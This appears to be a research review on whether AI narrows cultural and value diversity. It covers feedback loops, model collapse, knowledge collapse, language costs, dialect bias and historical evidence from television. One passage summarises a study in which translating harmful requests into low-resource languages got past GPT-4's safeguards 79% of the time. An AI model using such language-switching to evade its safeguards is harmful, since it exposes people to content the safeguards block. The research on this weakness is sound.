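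If λ1 stays the same as the number of users grows, the condition seems almost impossible to avoid with a billion users. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group gets larger. An AI that learns from a billion people also can't give much weight to any one of them. If it gives all its users together a total weight of 1, the number reduces to λ2, and beliefs lock only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Some people may trust it that much on tax law, but fewer are likely to on whether God exists.

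The bigger problem is that the theorem concerns a quantity with a true answer, and values may not have one. It isn't clear what would make a belief about how much a daughter owes her parents false, or what would count as a new measurement of it. The argument might still apply in part, since people could grow surer of a value because an AI trained on their own views keeps agreeing with them. But the theorem doesn't prove this, and it gives no reason to expect Western values to be the ones that lock in, because the AI in the model starts with no leaning of its own.

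Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 agents, all played by a small language model (GPT-4.1-Nano), held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an authority that they treated as an expert but that only summarised their own opinions. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics converged, usually near one end of the scale. On the topic of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion went from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the loop can produce convergence when the participants are copies of one model with instructions about how far to trust the authority. Real people also have new experiences and relatives who resist changing their minds, which might weaken the effect.

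The researchers tested for the loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, picked out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. If the loop is real, variety should start to fall faster whenever a new version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one.

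On the main measure of variety, the trend turned downward after all three model updates the researchers could test. But overall, value-related concepts became less varied among messages to GPT-4 and more varied among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards a fall in variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

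Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the falls occurred. They argue that other influences usually change gradually and so wouldn't produce a sudden turn on the day of an update. But a new version may also be better or worse at certain tasks, which could immediately change what people use it for. The messages also show what people asked about, which may differ from what they believed. The result is therefore weak evidence that the feedback loop is already narrowing anyone's values, but it is a reason for AI companies, which have far more data, to run a proper experiment.

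### Do models forget what is rare?

A feedback loop can also run from one AI model to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as the decline that occurs when models learn from the output of earlier models. The models lose rare material first, and later their output may barely resemble the original data.

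Rare content disappears mainly by chance when each AI model learns from the output of the one before. Suppose an idiom appears on average once in every 10,000 sentences. If a model generates 10,000 sentences for its successor to learn from, there is a 37% chance that none of them will contain the idiom. A successor that learns only from those sentences can't recover it. Common phrases are almost never lost this way, but over many generations chance alone removes more and more rare content.

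Shumailov and colleagues tested this by repeatedly retraining a small language model on text generated by its predecessor. Perplexity, a rough measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text. When they kept a random 10% of it in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

Researchers have disputed ever since whether this threatens real systems, partly because they define collapse differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, a model's error doubled and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

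Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly assume that developers delete all their old data after each generation, which developers don't do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that adding new AI-written text to the existing human text prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. However, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that mixing in real text doesn't generally solve the problem while a fixed share of the data is AI-written, and *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some kinds of models collapse badly even when old data accumulate. By contrast, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a theoretical paper on how language develops over generations of learners, predicts that models trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured set of data.

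Models are therefore unlikely to end up producing gibberish. But Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the loss of rare material is a real threat, and this loss is what matters for culture. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would do the most harm to communities with little text of their own.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much fresh human writing it takes to prevent this loss. Le trained simple word-prediction models for 12 generations on *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*, then counted how many of the rare words in the first generation's training text were still in the last generation's.

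| What each new model learned from | Rare words left, Darwin | Rare words left, Melville |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 18% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 47% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 73% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 87% |
| All text from every earlier generation | 100% | 100% |

A formula from genetics for how small populations lose rare variants by chance predicted these losses almost exactly. When Le kept only the half of the output that looked most plausible compared with a reference sample, 2% of Darwin's rare words survived, whereas 20% survived when Le kept a random half. Filtering for typical text therefore makes the loss much faster, and developers do filter text for quality, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

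These experiments counted words in two old books and used models far simpler than commercial ones. When Le used a small pretrained language model instead, 59% of the rare words survived ten generations without any fresh text, probably because each generation restarted from weights that already contained them.

### Outdated copies

Keeping all the old text solves the problem only if the world stands still. Le's main idea is that copying can fail in two ways. A copy can be incomplete, or it can be a perfect copy of something that is no longer true. Both fit into one formula for the share of facts that a long line of models ends up getting right:

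share right = φ ÷ (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − *u*))

Here φ is the chance that fresh text supplies a fact, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and *u* is the chance that the fact changes from one generation to the next. If φ is 0.2, σ is 0.9 and no facts change, the models get 71% of facts right. If 5% of facts change each generation, they get 63% right and give an outdated answer for another 8%. In experiments with 2,000 invented facts, models that started from their predecessors' weights recalled more facts when the facts stayed the same and gave more outdated answers when the facts changed.

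Training models on decades of old text seems to involve a trade-off that the debate over model collapse mostly misses. It protects rare dialects and minority customs, but it also preserves the attitudes of the time, which worried Bender and colleagues. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) similarly suggests that language models could preserve present norms by reproducing them worldwide and shaping the data used to train later models, though it treats their effect on cultural diversity as an open question. Developers can reduce the trade-off by giving more weight to recent text written by people rather than chatbots.

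### When people stop finding out for themselves

People may not keep producing new writing, because those who can ask an AI have less reason to find things out themselves. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they think is worth looking for. Information that nobody thinks to look for goes mostly unused, even if it is still available.

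In Peterson's model, 25 people can learn from the full range of knowledge or from AI answers, which may be cheaper but leave out anything far from the middle. They notice which source has recently been more useful, so they can go back to neglected knowledge when it becomes valuable. Even so, when AI answers were 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

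That number depends on a harsh assumption. In the main version, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40% of what there is to know. With a limit of two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The Copenhagen study found that the range of claims in chatbots' answers has mostly widened with newer models, so the milder version may be closer to the truth.

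In Peterson's model, public knowledge kept narrowing only when he added new generations that took the surviving range of ideas to be the full range. When the same people stayed in the model throughout, public knowledge lost its rarer parts but then stopped getting worse. The same process seems at least as plausible for values as for facts, as with the grandchild who knows Diwali only from a bland description.

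*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how people's incentives could lead to a more extreme result. When a doctor works through a difficult case, the effort helps that patient and adds a little to general medical knowledge. Accurate AI advice gives the doctor less reason to make that effort. As doctors put in less effort, the shared knowledge that both they and the AI rely on shrinks. If the AI is accurate enough and people reduce their effort enough in response, general knowledge in the model eventually disappears. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always make this outcome less likely.

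*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that collapse in this model is conditional, and unlikely where professional standards, curiosity or institutional duties keep people making the effort anyway. Many cultural practices have that kind of support. People who learn to cook for a festival, for example, usually have reasons other than getting information about food efficiently.

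Le's paper adds a reason to expect the process to stop by itself before everything is lost, based on a puzzle in the study of cultural evolution called Rogers' paradox. Copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, so it spreads, but the more people copy, the more often what they copy is out of date. Eventually learning is worth the effort again and some people go back to it. At that point, the population is no better off than if nobody had copied. People can escape the paradox by checking what they copy and learning for themselves when it fails, which is easier with a recipe than with marriage advice.

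The loop can also run without retraining, because many chatbots now look up web pages before they answer. An article based on a chatbot's answer can affect other answers as soon as it is online. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that this can happen even if a person wrote every word. A journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an original article about them has still published the model's list, and software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag it.

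### Less variety, slower progress

Less variety could also make a society worse at improving its skills, even while AI makes each person better at them. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from a well-known model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In this model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person. On average they fall short by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, so a few lucky or inventive learners do better than their teacher and become the next generation's teachers.

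Among *N* learners, the best typically ends up ahead of the teacher by about

β × ln *N* − α

With 1,000 learners, an average shortfall (α) of 4 and variation (β) of 1, the best learner gains about 2.9 points. If AI halves both α and β, the typical learner does better, but the best one gains only about 1.5 points, so skills improve half as fast from one generation to the next.

Zhong and colleagues compared people who let AI do most of the work with people who only took suggestions from it. They assumed that letting AI do the work reduces the shortfall and the variation by 50% each, while taking suggestions reduces the shortfall by 20% and the variation by 5%. The groups that let AI do the work were ahead at first, but the others overtook them after 18 generations. The 18 generations are not a forecast, because they depend on these assumed percentages.

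In a model by Zhong and colleagues, people copy whoever is doing well now, so if the population mixes freely, the habit of letting AI do the work spreads to everyone. More careful use of AI can survive if people belong to groups with strong boundaries, because groups that keep their variety do better in the long run, and Zhong and colleagues assume that successful groups can spread their habits. The model applies most directly to skills such as boatbuilding or surgery, where people can tell who is best. There is no agreed way to judge who is best at learning values, and a group that kept its own way of life might not gain any benefit that would make outsiders want to copy it.

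## Could AI that fits some cultures better widen inequality?

AI that fits some cultures better probably widens inequality already, but most of the current gap in who uses AI has other causes. Countries where people use AI least tend to have lower incomes and less reliable electricity and internet. These problems would limit AI use even if chatbots worked equally well in every language and suited every set of values.

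A farmer with no internet connection gets nothing from a chatbot. A speaker of Odia in eastern India who has a phone can use one, but it may work less well and cost more in Odia. A Nigerian who writes to it in fluent English gets fast, fluent answers, but its advice on marriage may suit a Swede better. A better connection would help the farmer but not the other two. Only the Nigerian's problem is purely one of cultural skew. The Odia speaker's problem is uneven language support, which often accompanies skew because both partly come from the text that developers had.

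A poor cultural fit could widen inequality by affecting who uses AI, how well it works for them, how it rates people when others use it to make decisions about them, and whose knowledge it presents as correct.

### Who uses AI

In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the difference in AI use between the Global North and the Global South grew from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.1 a year later. It was 12.6 points in the second-quarter figures given earlier. But the ratio barely changed, with people in the North 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at the start of that period and 1.78 times as likely at the end. So far, AI use in the South has grown at almost the same relative rate as in the North, from a lower base.

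Much of that ratio reflects internet access, which 90.1% of people have in the North and 65.7% have in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, which cuts the North's lead from 79% to 30%. This calculation is rough because Microsoft counts AI users aged 15 to 64 and internet users of all ages.

Income matters too. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 compared each country's use of Claude with the use expected from its working-age population. Use was 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore but only 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. English is an official language in all three countries, so language alone can't explain these differences. Anthropic also found that a 1% higher GDP per person was associated with 0.7% more use. At that rate, a country half as rich as another would use Claude about 38% less.

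Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that the link between income and AI adoption doesn't hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Something other than income must explain the differences between those countries, and language and cultural fit are two possible explanations.

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate the effect of language on AI use. It sorts 147 countries by how much digital text exists in each country's dominant language. In 2025, 9.9% of people used AI in countries whose dominant language has very little text, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for GDP per person, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1, so language accounts for less than a fifth of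 it. Even so, AI use in these countries would be 2.1 points, or about 20%, higher if language were not a barrier.

That estimate is uncertain. The researchers calculated it in four ways and got between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but two of the margins of error just included zero. They also classed Benin and Angola as countries with plenty of text, presumably because their official languages are French and Portuguese, though many people there speak other languages at home. Mistakes like this may hide part of the effect.

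No comparable estimate exists for cultural skew. The same method could produce one if it included each country's distance from the models on the cultural map. The countries at the top of Microsoft's ranking suggest that this distance does little to stop people who can afford the technology from using it. In March 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States. But most people in the Emirates are foreign workers, so the figure is weak evidence about Emirati culture.

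Researchers also disagree about whether poorer countries will catch up. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) suggested that AI use levels off at 25–40% in rich countries, which would give others time to close the gap. By March 2026, ten countries had passed 40%, so any ceiling must be higher than that.

People in poor countries also use AI for different things. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) found from conversations with a free chatbot that schooling took up a larger share of use in poorer countries, and leisure a larger share in richer ones. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework likewise took up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries. In poor countries, AI may therefore reach students first, at about the age when people form their values, and could have more influence than the low overall rate of use suggests.

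### Quality and price in different languages

Chatbots generally work best in English, but the gap has narrowed quickly for some large languages. On a general knowledge test, GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. On a harder test, GPT-5's scores in the two were within two points of each other. Microsoft credits better Japanese and Korean for some of the recent rise in AI use in Japan and South Korea. That is plausible, but OpenAI's popular image tools and Japan's new AI policies, introduced during the same period, may also have contributed.

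Japanese has a huge amount of text online, while most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have almost none. Results for Japanese are therefore a poor guide to how well AI will work for speakers of Guarani or Chichewa.

Safety can also differ by language. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried several of these languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, while the same requests in English almost always failed. GPT-4 is now out of date, so this result is evidence that such a gap can exist but doesn't show how large it is today.

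Price differences between languages are easier to measure. Developers who build a service on a commercial model usually pay for each token, and the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces. Sequences of characters that are common in a large sample of text become single tokens. The sample is mostly English, so a common English word is usually one token, while a word in a script that is rare in the sample may break into single letters or even smaller pieces. Each letter of the Odia script takes three bytes to store, so in the worst case it becomes three tokens.

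Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, took 2,009 English sentences with professional translations into the languages of India and calculated a ratio for each language:

token ratio = tokens in the translated sentences ÷ tokens in the English sentences

If every token costs the same, a ratio of 2 means that the same content costs twice as much. It also means that a model can process only half as much content at once.

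| Language | Ratio, GPT-4 | Ratio, GPT-4o | Ratio, Sarvam-30B (India) | Tokens in an average sentence, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 41 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 | 45 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 131 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 | 358 |

OpenAI cut the extra tokens Hindi needs compared with English by more than four-fifths between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose tokenizer GPT-5 also uses. But the ratio got slightly worse for Santali, which several million people speak, so an average improvement doesn't show that every language is catching up. The Sarvam column shows that the extra tokens aren't inherent in the languages, since a company that set out to serve India brought Odia's ratio down to 1.43. Script doesn't fully explain the gap either, because Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still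 needs almost twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer tested.

Arimbur and colleagues estimated the cost of running a customer-support chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a month. On GPT-4o it would cost about 56,600 rupees in English, 89,100 in Hindi and 283,600 in Odia. On Sarvam's larger model, the Odia version would cost about 5,100 rupees, an eleventh of what GPT-4o costs in English. The choice of model can therefore affect the cost far more than the language does. These estimates assume list prices and a fixed conversation length, and they don't account for the quality of the answers. All three researchers work for Havon AI, an Indian company, and have built their own tokenizer to reduce these costs.

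Other recent tests also find that the number of extra tokens a language needs depends heavily on the developer. On Google's tokenizer, no script that *M-GATE* (2026) tested needed more than 3.4 times as many tokens as English, while Khmer needed about 13 times as many on Mistral's and NVIDIA's. Models that are free to download can be among the worst. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o but about 4.5 times as many on two open models. Users of open models don't pay per token, but extra tokens slow the model and take up memory, which matters most on a cheap phone or an old computer.

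Users of free chatbots pay nothing for tokens in any language. Whoever builds a health line or homework helper in Odia bears the cost, so fewer such services are likely to exist.

### When AI judges people

An AI system can disadvantage people who never use it, if an employer, a school or a court uses it to judge them. The best-known evidence is about dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements in either African American English or standard American English and asked what the speaker was like, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models also convicted these speakers more often than speakers of standard American English (69% against 62%) and, in murder cases, sentenced them to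 death more often (28% against 23%).

When the researchers asked the models directly about Black people, the newer ones gave mostly positive descriptions. Post-training had taught them to avoid openly racist statements but had not removed the prejudice about dialect. An audit using only direct questions would have missed this prejudice. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, and nobody was using them to decide criminal cases.

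In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) compared seven regional dialects with standard German and found similar prejudice. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and made less favourable decisions about them. Telling the models that someone spoke a dialect made the bias stronger, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues had found for race. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

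The closest test of hiring across cultures is *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025), in which language models scored 100 transcripts of job interviews from Britain and 100 from India. The Indian candidates got lower scores even with identifying details removed, and the gap was linked to features such as sentence complexity and range of vocabulary. Changing the names of Indian candidates to suggest a different caste, region or gender made no significant difference. The two sets of interviews came from different people, so some of the gap could reflect what the candidates said. A better test would give the models the same answer written in Indian and in British English.

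If the models give higher scores to a British style of speaking, applicants have a reason to adopt one. The AI writing assistant described earlier widened Indians' vocabulary until it matched Americans', and a candidate who used it would probably score better. Unequal judgements could therefore make the way people present themselves more alike, as they try to avoid a penalty.

Whether this widens inequality depends on what the AI replaces. Human interviewers are also prejudiced about accents, and none of these results shows that the models are worse. Scale is the clearer difference. An applicant who meets a prejudiced interviewer can try another company, but if most companies use the same model, the next company will probably give the applicant the same low score.

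### Whose knowledge counts

Some critics worry more about whose views are accepted as right than about money or jobs. They often draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who introduced the term epistemic injustice in 2007 for wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge. In one form, listeners believe someone less because of prejudice about who they are. In another, a society lacks the concepts a group needs to make sense of its own experience, usually because that group had no part in shaping the society's shared concepts.

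The dialect experiments come close to testing the first form, since the models judged people differently for saying the same thing. A direct test would give a model a claim, such as one about treating a fever, attribute it to a midwife in Ghana or in Denmark, and measure how far the model accepts it. If the midwife's country made no difference when both midwives had equal training and experience, that would count against the charge.

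The second form fits the Copenhagen researchers' finding that chatbots' claims about a country often follow the English Wikipedia article more closely than the local one. Jarvis and colleagues cite research showing that models also invent more false facts about minority groups. Letting a model search the web may not be enough to fix this. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) describes experiments in which search improved models' scores on cultural facts but didn't make them seem more familiar with the culture, and sometimes made their answers more stereotyped.

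A model can also get manners wrong, for example by translating a message accurately but dropping a kinship term that shows respect to an older cousin. If software marks the respectful version as wordy or wrong, people who use such terms have to spend extra effort correcting it, like the Indian writers who gained less time per accepted suggestion than the Americans.

The broader charge of "AI colonialism" is usually that companies in rich countries take text and cheap labour from poorer ones, decide how the resulting systems behave, and sell them back. The claim about text has some support. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying for the writing in a training dataset, even at low wages, would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Almost none of the writers were paid. But this applies to bloggers in Ohio as well as in Accra, so unpaid text alone doesn't make the relationship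 colonial.

The charge depends more on control. Chang argues that communities should be able to decide who collects their language, correct serious errors and refuse reuse, and that asking for their opinion doesn't give them that authority. Evidence that companies routinely ignored such requests, or that the gains from a language's data went almost entirely abroad, would support the charge. The charge would be weaker if communities could cheaply adapt an open model on their own terms, as some national AI projects hope to do.

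### Does the disadvantage compound?

The long-term worry is that people may switch to a more widely spoken language if a chatbot works badly in their own. They would then write less in their own language, leaving less text to train the next model. That model would work worse in the language, leading more people to switch.

Chang makes this argument about Hakka, a Chinese language that a minority in Taiwan speaks. A language usually drops out of particular activities, such as school or office work, before it loses all its speakers. AI could speed this up by making Hakka less practical for those activities, even for people who value it as much as ever. Many people enjoy mixing languages, so Chang counts as a loss only the extra switching that AI causes among people who would have preferred to continue in Hakka.

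The paper offers eight propositions for others to test but no new data. It says that existing studies show plausible mechanisms but don't prove that AI is causing any minority language to decline. The strength of the evidence varies a lot from step to step.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Poor service leads to less use of AI, or to use in another language | Moderate: lower use where languages have little text, and unusually heavy use of English where models served local languages badly |
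| Less use of AI in a language leads to less human writing in it | Nothing direct |
| Less text leads to a worse next model | Strong in general, but newer models have improved in many languages anyway |
| The gap grows with each round | None yet: Misra and colleagues found no significant change between 2024 and 2025 |

The second row is the weakest. Most people don't publish their conversations with a chatbot, and those who use English to get a chatbot's help with an essay may still message their family in Hakka. One year is also too short to rule out a slow spiral.

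Even if every step in the loop holds, the losses may level off. Suppose that 10% less new text in a language makes the next model slightly worse, and that enough people switch as a result to reduce new text by another 1%. If the next round reduces it by 0.1%, and so on, the total loss levels off at about 11%. The total keeps growing only if each round's loss is at least as large as the one before.

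AI-written text could make the loop stronger. A million machine-written pages would hardly be noticeable in English but could outnumber all the pages people have written in a small language. Human writing is also expensive to collect, so communities with little of it may be tempted to fill the gap with generated text. In a simple theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues use, reducing an AI system's error tenfold takes ten times as much data if people wrote all of it, but a hundred times as much if AI wrote a tenth of it. Filters meant to remove AI-written text could add to the damage by misclassifying unusual human writing as AI-written.

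Better AI could also harm a small language by favoring one of its dialects. If a chatbot learns one dialect of Hakka from official documents and schoolbooks, more people may write Hakka while its other dialects fade. Judged by the number of pages written in Hakka, this would look like a success, because a page count doesn't measure the loss of dialects.

### The case that AI narrows inequality

Someone with a good doctor, lawyer and tutor gains less from a chatbot than someone with none of them. Even advice that fits a culture imperfectly may be much better than no advice, and this is the main reason to expect AI to reduce inequality.

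A trial in Nigeria gives this argument some support. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) report on a six-week after-school programme in which secondary school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, under a teacher's guidance. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations more than that of students who were not offered the programme. The comparison students got no extra lessons, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot teaches better than a teacher would in the same time. But many of the students in the programme would otherwise have had no tutor.

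Cost is also becoming less of an obstacle. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing countries can gain most from cheap, specialised systems adapted to local languages, and don't need to build the most advanced models themselves. Sarvam's prices for Odia suggest such systems are realistic for a language with tens of millions of speakers, though perhaps not for one with 50,000. Translation helps smaller groups by letting them use what others have written in more widely spoken languages.

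Poor users can benefit greatly from AI and still fall further behind if richer users gain more. The UN Development Programme warned of this in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a report on AI and inequality between countries. Experience may also widen the gap, because people get better results from Claude the longer they have used it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. This favours countries that started early, though some of the pattern could arise because people who get poor results give up.

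Reducing economic inequality can also conflict with preserving cultural differences. The Nigerian students improved their English, which may raise their incomes. A programme like theirs can narrow the economic gap between Nigeria and richer countries, but it can also give students another reason to study, work and write in a language they don't speak at home.

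## What has kept cultures different so far, and would it hold?

National values have moved apart since 1981, even though satellite television, Hollywood films and the internet spread across most of the world in those years. So contact with rich Western countries doesn't by itself make other societies resemble them. But television has changed people's attitudes and behaviour when its stories seemed to be about people like them. A chatbot can seem local far more easily than a foreign film.

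### Forty years of surveys

Many people assume that modern life weakens all traditional cultures in much the same way. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* calls this the "radiation theory" of modernisation, because radiation harms people whatever they believe. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tested whether values have converged, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries.

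They took the 40 questions about values that the survey asked in all seven waves, from 1981 to 2022, and put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. For each question and wave, they calculated each country's average answer and then the standard deviation of those averages. If the standard deviation rises over time, countries are moving apart on that question.

The spread between countries tended to rise for 27 of the 40 questions, with the biggest increases on personal freedom and obedience. Between the first wave and the last, it grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

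Across all 40 questions, the change was much smaller. Jackson and Medvedev also measured how far each country was from the median country. For example, Albania once scored 0.57 on the importance of teaching children hard work when the median was 0.55, a distance of 0.02. On average, this distance grew by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. Most of the divergence came from a few questions on which Western countries changed a great deal.

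The survey also added many countries over the years, and a more varied set of countries would look like divergence even if nobody's values had changed. One analysis covered 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the last, so the percentages above may be too high. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the test on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries had also moved apart by the 2000s, with no significant further change in the 2010s.

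Countries' values can grow further apart even when they are changing in the same direction. On the 0-to-1 scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between about 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both societies became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half. *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis in which self-expression values like this one rose in almost all the nations studied, but fastest in the most advanced economies. Jackson and Medvedev found little change in the averages for Asia and Africa. In both analyses, the world as a whole drifted towards self-expression, but countries did not converge.

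Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, grew more alike. The link between how far apart two countries are and how much their values differ strengthened from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last, and countries with similar religions also had similar values. Only income per person predicted which countries had unusual values, and mainly in Europe; a standard index of globalisation did not. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that wealth may lead non-Western countries to affirm their own traditions, but did not test this.

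These questions matter for AI because language models' answers to them lean most consistently in the same direction. A model that considers divorce and homosexuality justifiable is close to Canadian views and further from Pakistani views than it would have been in 1981. In the earlier illustration, AI shrank the gap between two societies by 1% a year, a made-up but fairly strong rate. That would not have stopped the divergence on homosexuality, where the spread between countries grew by an average of 2.2% a year, but it would have roughly cancelled the divergence on obedience, which averaged 0.9% a year. The divergence on these questions levelled off after the fifth wave, which began in 2005, so a weaker influence might now be enough to narrow the gaps.

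The surveys can't rule out that foreign media had an effect, because values might have diverged even more without Hollywood. Studies of what happened when television arrived in particular places provide better evidence.

### What television changed

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) uses surveys of 2,700 households in 180 Indian communities, most of them rural, between 2001 and 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the communities during that period. Women there became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife or to want a son rather than a daughter. They also reported more freedom to go out without permission, and had fewer children. Between 45% and 70% of the difference in attitudes and behaviour between rural and urban areas disappeared within two years. On average, villages had received cable only six or seven months before the interviewers returned.

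Attitudes had not been changing faster in the villages that were about to get cable, even though cable companies tend to start in richer and more crowded villages, where attitudes might have been changing anyway. Some women may have learned from television what an interviewer would like to hear, but this wouldn't explain the fall in births. It is less clear whether the effect would last. Anthropologists who watched television arrive in Brazilian communities thought its influence was greatest in the first few years, when people paid it the most attention.

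Data from Brazil cover a longer period. The share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and most of the country watched the evening soap opera on one network, Rede Globo. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, report that in 115 of these soap operas, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had one. The average Brazilian woman in 1970 could expect to have almost six children.

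Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, so researchers could compare areas before and after it arrived. Once an area had the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was 6% lower, about the same effect as two more years of schooling. Births began to fall only after the signal arrived. The chance fell by 11% for women aged 35 to 44 but did not change significantly for those under 25. Brazil's fertility rate halved between 1970 and 1991, so the soap operas can explain only a small part of the fall.

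A second Brazilian network, SBT, relied on programmes imported from Mexico and the United States. Its arrival had no significant effect on births. La Ferrara and colleagues think this is because viewers did not see the imported shows as realistic pictures of Brazilian life. Globo, by contrast, set its serials in familiar places, and its characters celebrated holidays when the audience did. Where Globo was available, parents were also more likely to name children after its characters.

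The most popular cable shows in India were also domestic productions, including a serial about a rich industrial family in Mumbai. In both countries, television seems to have made viewers more like their own country's urban middle class. This can happen while national values move apart, because an Indian farmer who becomes more like people in Mumbai need not become more like people in Toronto.

### Barriers around a culture

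In their 2009 book *Cosmopolitan Communications*, the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued that a series of "firewalls" had kept foreign media from changing national cultures as much as many people feared. Some countries import few foreign programmes because they trade little. Some governments censor what comes in. Many people are too poor to have a television or an internet connection. Even when a foreign programme gets through, viewers judge it by the values they learned as children, and can turn it off. On this account, foreign media should have the most influence in open, free and rich societies.

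Consistent with the last barrier, Jackson and Medvedev's review of earlier research found that people often prefer national or regional programmes even when foreign ones are freely available. It found no clear evidence that people who watch foreign programmes adopt foreign values. Researchers who use radio or television drama to change norms in non-Western societies have usually worked with local organisations to make the drama specific to the culture.

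Some of these barriers would also hold against AI. About a third of people in the Global South have no internet, and governments can block a chatbot as they can a website. Trade barriers matter less, since a free chatbot doesn't need a local cinema or broadcaster to reach people.

The preference for local content probably protects people least. A chatbot can write in the user's language and mention local places and food while its advice still has the individualist lean that the ten-country study found. If La Ferrara and colleagues are right about why Globo had more influence than SBT, such a chatbot's influence would be closer to Globo's.

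But it lacks one of Globo's advantages. Between 60 and 80 million people watched a typical serial, so viewers knew their neighbours had seen the same divorce or the same small family, and could talk about it with them the next day. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't show what other people in town would accept. Someone might come to agree with the chatbot that she should live alone and still not do it, because she expects her relatives to disapprove.

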